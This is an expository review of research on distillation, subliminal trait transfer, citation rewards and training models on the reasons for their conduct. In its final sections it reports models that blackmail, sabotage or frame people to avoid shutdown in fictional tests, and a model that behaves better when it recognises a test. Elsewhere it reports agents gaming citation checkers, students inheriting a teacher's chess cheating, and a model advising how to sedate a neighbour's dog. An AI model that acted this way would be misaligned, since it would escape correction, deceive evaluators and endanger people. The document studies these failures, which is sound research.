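| OlympiadBench | 1,275 | 8,616 | 6.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 825 | 15,902 | 19.3 |

This student wrote four times as much on AIME problems as on MATH500 problems, while the starting model wrote only slightly more on AIME. The student did learn to write more on the harder test, but these are averages over whole tests, so it might still write too much or too little on individual problems.

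### Do the checks change the answer?

The length of a reasoning trace doesn't show whether a student model is checking an answer or still looking for one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by finding the first point in each trace where the model has an answer and treating everything after it as reflection. In a trace that Lippmann and Yang print, a model works out that a juggler has four blue golf balls, writes "let me double-check" and gets four again. Kang, Deng and colleagues would call this a confirmatory reflection, as opposed to a corrective one, which replaces a wrong answer with a right one.

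One study analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight models, some distilled and some trained by reinforcement learning, on five mathematics tests. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A check of a correct answer should confirm it, and these models were often right the first time, so the 90% is not as bad as it sounds. When Kang, Deng and colleagues automatically stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so its error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. By that measure, reflection had been removing about a fifth of the errors, although the program that detected answers may sometimes have stopped the model too early. Reflection was also more frequent on easy tests than on hard ones, even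 though the hard ones had more errors to find.

To test how reflection in training data affects students, Kang, Deng and colleagues cut off reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting datasets, which had equal numbers of tokens. On average, students trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection for only 0.3, even though the students trained on the most reflection wrote about 5,600 more tokens of it per answer. The researchers suspect that long traces help because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

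Perhaps the students had seen too few checks that found anything. To test this, the researchers collected about 6,000 problems for which they had both a trace with a successful correction and a trace that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective traces from none to all. Accuracy barely changed, and neither did the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one:

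| Share of corrective traces | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Training on thousands of examples of successful correction did not make these student models better at correcting themselves. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn by imitation to sound as if it is checking its work without learning how to check it.

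Reinforcement learning did no better at improving reflection in the two cases examined. It improved first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1. A reward for correct final answers doesn't require a model to reach them by correcting mistakes, so weak checking isn't limited to models that copy reasoning.

The method misses checks that a model makes before its first answer. If a model notices and fixes a slip halfway through a calculation, Kang, Deng and colleagues count the result as a good first try, so some of the improvement in first answers could come from these earlier checks. The results also cover only mathematics, where a wrong step often leads to a visible contradiction. *Illusions of reflection* (2025), in which models reconsidered their work on an open-ended task, also reports systematic failures.

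None of these studies ran the planted-error test on the same model before and after it copied traces, so their results support only the narrower conclusion that copying traces makes a student better at reaching an answer and much more likely to write that it has checked it. The phrase "let me double-check" in such a trace gives a reader little reason to trust the answer more, unless it is followed by a calculation that could have come out differently.

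## When does imitation pass on more than style?

DeepSeek's student models solved far more competition problems after training on R1's traces, and the 2023 model that imitated ChatGPT on a narrow set of questions became more accurate on questions of that kind, so the strong claim that imitation teaches only form is false. It is harder to tell whether a given gain came from the teacher or from ability the student already had, since both happen. A few examples can bring out a lot of existing ability, but further gains take much more data. Some traits even pass between models through text that shows no sign of them.

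### A thousand good answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote the answers for 200 of them.

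Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003 in 65%. They tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise its helpfulness scores from ChatGPT. But adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised its share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can't have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it needed for these chats.

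On this view, imitating style is enough when the base model already has the knowledge. If a model has already learned when the bridge opened, fine-tuning only has to teach it to answer the question instead of continuing it with more questions. But the evidence was mostly ratings, and raters had also missed the factual errors of the ChatGPT copies. The flat helpfulness scores could mean that the model's style had stopped improving while its abilities could still improve.

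### Abilities that grow with more examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task. They evaluated the models on tests with answer keys and also had GPT-4o choose the better answers.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o prefers LIMA data | GPT-4o prefers task data |
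|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions needing several facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. On the other test, its preferences matched the answer key, so ratings are not always misleading.

Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions needing several facts, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

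$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 4, doubling accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. The errors changed along the way. Mistakes of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept falling up to the full training set. This supports the weak version of the claim, because the student picked up the form long before it had finished improving at the task.

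Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can add facts. They trained models on 100 news events that happened after the models' pre-training data ended, then asked questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37% for the base model, and from 27% to 55% for a model they had first trained on multi-step questions. But the training data stated all of those facts, and a student model can't learn a fact from its teacher if the teacher's outputs never include it.

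Better scores after more training could still reflect easier access to old abilities. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to measure how much a model needs to be given. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, for a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

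This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score with access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the pre-trained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. Without such a program, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A few hundred bytes are too few to supply arithmetic skill from scratch, so the model largely had the ability already. The last gains can require a much longer program. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights, though a shorter program may exist.

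Vergara-Browne and colleagues read this as support for the hypothesis. But they set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so their version makes superficiality a matter of degree, which is compatible with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. The result also concerns general skills (mathematics, translation and instruction following) rather than factual knowledge, and a 545-byte program is too small to supply thousands of missing dates or DOIs.

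### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't refer to it, which looks like the reverse of copying form without substance. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tends to name the owl. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly required the teacher and student to share a base model.

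Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical reason: training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version of the argument needs only one small step. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input $x$, its output has changed by about $J_x \Delta_T$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Therefore

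$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J_x \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about, so training on numbers can also shift its answers about animals. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

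Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in that direction, and training shifts the student's in nearly the same one. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the trait. Different models usually represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

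Skills can pass this way too, not just a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer ordinary requests. They removed examples that mentioned counting letters or spelling, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on 11,000 of the rest. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. It reached 59.8% when training changed only the attention layers of both the teacher and the student. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When the student was a Nemotron model instead, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

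Their other skill was predicting the four numbers produced by a small, randomly generated neural network, which no student could have seen before. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those numbers. After training on the text of the teacher's unrelated answers, a student gave the required four whole numbers every time, up from 0.1% before training, but its predictions explained none of the variation. Another student, trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. So students learned part of the skill from the probabilities, but only the answer format from the text alone.

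Later work suggests that a shared base model is not strictly required, but that transfer is much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues trained small Pythia models on a teacher's numbers. Among students with the teacher's base model, 97% acquired a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pre-training data, the share was 19% and the typical gain was less than one point. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast. After training on numbers from a Qwen model, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

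On-policy distillation passed preferences from one base model to a different one more reliably, in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tried. But in this method the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, including the names of animals. When the researchers left those names out of a related version of the training, the effect fell sharply. Much of what the student learned was therefore visible in the probabilities, though not in the text.

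Hidden transfer is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. A developer therefore couldn't rely on it to pass on good judgment. It can also pass on bad habits. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on numbers and token probabilities from a teacher steered to cheat at chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

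### Names and tool-use habits

Ordinary answers can also pass on more than style. In forum experiments from August 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 requests while imitating one of the others. The experimenters removed explicit references to identity and trained three open models on the answers. According to a classifier, the trained models' writing moved about 11 percentage points towards the imitated model, but they claimed to be that model only 0.3 points more often. They named the family of the model that had actually written the data 17.7 points more often than models trained on human answers did.

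Something in the answers evidently remained after their style was changed. The 17.7 points are probably an overestimate of this effect, because training on human answers also made the students less likely to state their original identity. Using another model's name is also not a sign of ability, since a DeepSeek model that calls itself Claude has learned to make a false statement about itself.

Tool use is a better test of substance, because an agent has to act on what it finds. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks. They then measured how closely the fine-tuned model's habits matched those of Claude and of DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

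| Habit | Match with Claude, before → after | Match with R1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passing results from one tool to the next | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Choosing optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Checking before and after changes, retrying after errors | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |

The student copied Claude's flow of data almost completely, but some of that increase in similarity must come from general competence, since the student also became more like R1. Its checking habits moved only slightly towards Claude's. The training records came from the benchmark used for testing, so the habits may not carry over to other work. A close match also doesn't show that the student completed more tasks.

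It is much less clear how far industrial-scale copying closes the gap to the leading models. Developers combine it with their own pre-training and reinforcement learning, so a higher score doesn't show what the teacher contributed. Resemblance to the teacher is also a poor guide to its contribution. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional tool choices slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did, and suggested that Kimi-K2 had inherited Claude's habits. But every model they compared with both Claude and GPT-5 was closer to Claude, and R1's margin was larger than Kimi-K2's (7.7 points against 5.8).

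### Conditions for successful imitation

The evidence that imitation passes on more than style is strongest when the student model already has the knowledge or skill. Very short training programs bring out much of a base model's ability, larger base models improved the 2023 copies more than extra data did, and models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. The news-event experiment shows that a student can also learn new facts, but it added only 100, each stated in the training data.

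There is also good evidence that the examples need to cover the task densely. Accuracy rose with the amount of task-specific data in three families of models. DeepSeek's distilled models became good at mathematics by learning from reasoning traces, but Yang and colleagues report that they succeed at too few tool-use tasks for their habits to be analysed. The dataset doesn't have to be narrow, since Feuer and colleagues found that models trained on large, broad datasets often outperformed those trained on narrow ones, even on the narrow datasets' subjects.

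There is strong evidence that traits the text doesn't show pass on only when the two models share a base model, although most of it comes from artificial tasks and small students. Skills that are visible in the text can pass between different base models, as they did when Qwen and Llama models were trained on R1's outputs. A company that copies a competitor's chatbot usually starts from a different base model, so its model will probably learn mainly what the chatbot's answers make explicit.

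There is moderate evidence that imitation works best when the quality of an answer is visible in its wording. The drop in toxicity among the ChatGPT copies fits this. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also fits, as it reports that superficial adjustments alone could remove safety and toxicity problems but could not account for everything that alignment training teaches. LIMA's training data included only 13 examples of harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse when the harm was implicit. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it.

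## How can a model be trained to cite what it used?

When a model learns by copying cited answers, its training loss is the same whether or not the teacher read the sources. Other training signals do depend on the sources. Some reward citations that people find convincing, some reward citations that support the sentence, and a few reward citations that the answer depended on. Rewarding citations that support the sentence has made research agents several points more accurate. Removing a source and checking what changes comes closest to measuring whether the model used it, but this test fails in predictable cases.

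### Quotes that convince people

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and quote from the open page, and it then wrote an answer from its quotes. It first learned by imitation, from about 6,000 records of people doing the same task. The researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a reward model on most of them to predict such choices. When they sampled 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, people preferred it to an answer from imitation alone 68% of the time.

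In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that follows each answer with an exact quote from a web page. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quote convinced them of it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the rates on the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

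Raters and the reward model saw the chosen quote but not the rest of the page, so GopherCite faced no penalty for leaving out a qualification that appeared two paragraphs later. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure for training WebGPT encourages the model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. In one of their examples, someone asks whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, and WebGPT replies that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They present this answer as a case of relying on a poor source.

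Neither reward tested whether the quote had shaped the answer. GopherCite wrote its answer before its quote. The page was in the prompt throughout, so the model could have drawn on it, but it would have earned the same reward by answering without the page and then finding a quote to support the answer. Menick and colleagues say their method doesn't try to guarantee faithfulness in this sense.

### Rewarding support

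A support reward is narrower than a preference because it measures only whether the source backs the sentence. A language model usually does the checking.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used such a reward to train search agents on questions that take several steps. An invented example would be to name the engineer of the bridge that replaced a ferry in a certain novelist's birthplace. Before training, a language model splits the question into single statements with blanks: the novelist was born in town A, bridge B replaced the ferry at A, and engineer C designed B. After the agent answers, the checker awards a point for each statement that meets three conditions. The answer must fill in the blanks, the cited pages must support the completed statement, and a chain of supported statements must connect it to the final answer. The reward is

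$$R = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, o\, \hat{s}$$

where $o$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent attempts each question several times, and $\hat{s}$ is the attempt's points divided by the highest number that any attempt earned. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a correct answer with half as many points as the best attempt earns $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

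The agents, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, first learned to imitate 832 search records from a stronger model, GLM-4.6. Adding the citation reward to reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on four search benchmarks by 5.1 points for the smaller agent and 2.6 for the larger one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. When the agents could work with twice as much text, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. At that length, both agents were slightly less accurate after training with the answer-only reward than after imitation alone. Agents trained with the answer-only reward tended to choose an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the others.

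These gains are in finding answers, and the evidence on citations is thinner. On a set of questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents could finish, the cited pages supported an average of 6.6 out of about 10 statements after training with the citation reward, compared with 6.2 after imitation and 5.3 after answer-only training. So the citation reward mostly prevented the decline that answer-only training caused, and improved slightly on imitation.

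*RSAT* (2026) shows a larger effect on a simpler task, in which small models answer questions about tables and cite the cells. It reports that supervised fine-tuning already taught the models to write valid cell coordinates. When trained without the reward for what the paper calls faithfulness, a Qwen model still cited cells in the correct format and answered about as accurately, but its faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. The remaining rewards included one for citing few cells, which may have made the drop larger.

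### How a model can satisfy the checker

The simplest way for a model to game a citation reward is to cite everything. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer to prevent this, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which calls it "citation hacking", penalizes irrelevant documents. An agent can also earn reward for statements unrelated to its answer. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues dropped the requirement for a connected chain, the smaller agent's average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. When they instead kept the requirement but also rewarded citations in wrong answers, accuracy was 27.1%, below the 28.7% for the answer-only reward.

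Other loopholes come from how the checker's task is worded. Zhang, Lv and colleagues' checker reads all the cited pages together, so an agent can attach a citation to the wrong sentence without being penalized. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the prompt for judging a citation's relevance accepts a passage that supports "some key points" of the statement. A page that gives only the bridge's daily traffic could then pass as a source for a sentence that gives both the traffic and the opening date.

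The checker also makes mistakes, and training would reinforce them. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as checkers on 624 pairs of claims and sources, after introducing errors into about 60% of the claims. In one pair, the claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. Only about 115 of the sources supported their claims. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of these good citations, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. But the published scores imply that about 43% of the citations GPT-5.4-mini accepted were unsupported, compared with 16% for GPT-OSS-120B.

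An agent trained with the stricter checker might learn to cite less or hedge more, and one trained with the more lenient checker might learn to write citations that merely pass. These are predictions, since Leung and colleagues didn't train any agents. They also used a single, deliberately difficult report. A more expensive checker wouldn't necessarily help. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in accuracy on factual support were within the margin of error.

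An agent might guess 1931, then search for a page with that date and cite it. Even a perfect checker would give that agent full reward, even if the agent would have ignored any page that gave the date as 1932.

### Removing the cited text

To test use, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, remove the cited text and measure whether the model becomes less likely to write the same statement. They then keep only the cited text and measure whether the statement stays likely. The model works from a document with numbered sentences and cites those numbers. If $C$ is the whole document, $E$ the cited sentences and $r$ the statement, the two scores are

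$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

and their sum is the reward:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

A large drop means the statement needed the cited text. A hold near or above zero means the cited text was enough by itself.

The table applies the formula to the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931". The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural, and whole passages replace the numbered sentences.

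| Citation | Probability with all passages | Without the cited text | With only the cited text | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3], the only passage with the date | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.83 |
| [2], which describes the old ferry | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −2.77 |
| [3], when the model already knew the date | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| [3], when passage [5] also gives the date | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
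| [3] and [5] together | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 2.80 |

The first two rows separate a source the model used from a decorative one. In the third row, the test correctly shows that the passage made little difference. But SelfCite only ranks possible citations against each other, and leaving the sentence uncited would score −0.06 by the same formula, so it would still choose [3]. The reader couldn't tell that the model would have given the date without it. In the fourth row, the model may well have taken the date from [3], but removing that passage changes almost nothing because [5] is still there. Citing both passages solves this, but the reward then favours citing every duplicate.

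Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a Llama model that had learned to cite by imitation. It was trained on 45,000 cited answers produced with stronger commercial models, with the source documents included in its prompt. They evaluated it with citation F1, which combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how much of the cited text is relevant. LongCite-8B scored 73.8 out of 100, while an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama of the same size, prompted with one example, scored 19.7. So imitation can teach a model to cite quite well when it has access to the documents its teacher used.

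SelfCite raised F1 to 77.5 by sampling ten citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward. Training the model on 2,000 examples to prefer those citations to its original ones gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and doing both gave 79.1. Answer accuracy barely changed. Anthropic's commercial citation tool, which uses a much larger model, scored 81.3.

The reward can also be exploited with longer citations, which tend to score better because deleting more text usually removes more of whatever the statement depended on. When Chuang and colleagues trained on the preferred citations without correcting for length, the average citation grew from 83.5 tokens to 152.9, and F1 on one of the five test sets fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They then padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer showed which citation was better. With this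 correction, F1 on that test set rose to 71.5.

However, F1 measures support, as judged by GPT-4o. The results therefore show that a reward based on use produces better-supported citations, which is useful, but they don't show that the model came to rely more on what it cites. Running the planting test before and after training would have given more direct evidence, but Chuang and colleagues didn't do this.

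### Training a model to report what it relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, handle the known-fact problem by letting the model say that it relied on nothing. Suppose a user suggests that the bridge opened in 1931 and the model agrees. The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model says 1931 at most once, and as not influential if the model says it three or four times. If the model says it twice, they discard the case. They then rewrite only the last line of the model's original response, to "RELIED ON: your suggested answer (1931)" if the suggestion was influential and "RELIED ON: none" if it wasn't, and fine-tune the model on the result.

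They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on influential and non-influential information, so guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading commercial and open models that were asked, but not trained, to add such a line scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. Two smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 also improved, from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.62 to 0.85.

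The method uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a control experiment shows that it worked because the final lines matched their examples. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on the same lines shuffled between examples, scored 0.50. It had learned to write the line but not when the line was true, just as the student with randomly placed "I don't know" labels had learned only to abstain. A third copy learned to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning trace. The trace scored 0.74, but the final answer, the only part a user would see, stayed at 0.50.

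The skill carried over only partly to other sources. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B became worse at reporting its reliance on tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on four types of source corrected this and helped with some types the model hadn't seen. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, accuracy improved only to 0.75–0.79. If the deciding piece was another AI's answer, the Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases.

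Duplicates are still a problem. If two passages give the date, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the method would label both as having no influence, even if the model could not have given the date without them. Removing them together would reveal the dependence, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of passages. The tests also used short answers, where changes are easy to detect. A paragraph that blends five sources is much harder to compare with its replacement.

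Khan and Bhuyan found that rewarding correct answers didn't make citations measurably more faithful. They suggest using their planting test in training, by penalizing the model when its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. This needs no checker, but they haven't trained a model with it. If the planted words always came at the end of a passage, the model might just learn to distrust odd endings.

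### Guarantees built into the system

A developer can also make some bad citations impossible. WebGPT's quote command worked only if the text appeared on the open page. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, GopherCite produced exact quotes about 75% of the time. For the rest, the program restricted the model to tokens that continued a real quote. *ATTRICITE* (2026) applies a similar rule to scholarly references. Its agent reads a passage with a missing citation and searches for candidates. It must choose a paper it has retrieved and matched to a record in the Semantic Scholar index, so unlike a model citing from memory, it can't invent one.

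The model can still choose the wrong paper to cite. *ATTRICITE* addresses this by rewarding the agent for finding the paper that the passage's author originally cited. This reward doesn't require a checker to read the paper, but it gives no credit for an equally good source and rewards the agent for repeating an author's mistake.

In the GopherCite study, answers with genuine quotes often failed to satisfy raters. The study paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and only 3.5% of the pairs satisfied the raters. Using the article's first sentence instead raised this to 19.1%. On questions that asked for an explanation, a version of the model that was given just a few examples and could produce only exact quotes satisfied them 20.7% of the time.

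These restrictions also can't show that an agent used a page, since it can open and cite one without relying on it. Some systems run a separate search to add citations after the answer is complete. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design because the cited pages, even if all are real and relevant, weren't used to write the answer.

### What each signal costs and misses

The costs below are for training, except that restricting citations also requires a filter while the system is in use.

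| Signal | Main cost | Failure it reduces | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Paid ratings (GopherCite's reward model used 33,242 rated pairs) | Quotes that plainly don't fit the answer | Cherry-picked or misleading quotes |
| Restriction to retrieved text | A filter on the output | Invented sources and misquotations | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Support checker | About one model call for each claim and source | Sources that are on topic but don't back the claim | Post-rationalisation, and whatever the checker gets wrong |
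| Removal of cited text, as in SelfCite | Up to ten possible citations per statement, each scored with and without the rest of the document | Decorative citations | Facts the model already knew, and a bias towards citing too much |
| Repeated answers without the source | Four extra answers for each source | Credit for a source that made no difference | Duplicate sources, and types of source missing from training |
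| Planting penalty (proposed) | One extra answer for each claim tested | Citations that follow matching words | Stable citations that the model still chose afterwards |

A developer can combine several of these methods, because they fail in different cases. Restricting citations to retrieved text is easy enough to do everywhere, and a support checker then catches most of the problems a reader could find by opening the cited page. Tests of whether the model used a source take more effort and work best on short statements with a single source. They are most worthwhile when readers can't easily judge the source.

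## Does teaching the reasons for a behaviour work better than showing examples?

Rewards for calibrated confidence or supported citations each improve one sign of trustworthiness. A trustworthy answer also depends on judging when a caveat, a refusal or a source is needed. Developers can't write an example for every such case, so what the model learns has to carry over to cases it never saw. In most direct comparisons, training that explains a behaviour has carried over better than training that only shows it. But those comparisons usually change other things besides the reasons, and OpenAI found that a related method had little effect on realistic tests.

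### Good conduct, with and without the reasoning

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and used three tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

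The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. For another version, they sampled the answers under extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well, but it discussed the ethics of its choice more often.

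In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
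|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasoning in these transcripts is the explanation the user sees, because the researchers had switched off Claude's private thinking. Dataset size doesn't explain the differences, since a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts per dataset gave similar results. Asking for advice instead of action wasn't enough on its own, as the advice data left misbehaviour at 19% without the final rewrite.

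Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their datasets differ in both. In one transcript written under the extra instructions, the assistant plans to object openly to an unfair rule and take the matter through proper channels. In one written without them, it mostly declines to commit sabotage. The rewrite could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. The results show that better answers generalise better, and explicit reasoning is probably a large part of why they were better.

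### Why the tests improved and the audits didn't

Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the overall audit measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on test-like cases and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

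Examples this similar fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every transcript an AI finds compromising emails, learns that it will be shut down and does nothing wrong. A model could predict all those endings with the rule "don't coerce people" or with "do nothing drastic when compromising emails appear beside a shutdown notice". Both rules would give the same training loss, but only the first would help if the temptation were to hide a failed safety check. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about preference labels: a single choice between two answers can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

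Explanations narrow the possibilities because the student now has to predict sentences about privacy, coercion and legitimate authority. These vary from case to case, and a rule about emails predicts them badly. The reasons are also in the training text, and they use ethical ideas that already appeared in the model's pre-training data. In the bridge example, the passages are missing from the training text, and a student could not learn when the bridge opened from an explanation of why accuracy matters.

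Some direct evidence suggests that models' good conduct depends on how a case looks on the surface. In a variant of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Training on test-like cases may have made the model better at recognising tests, though nobody has shown that it did.

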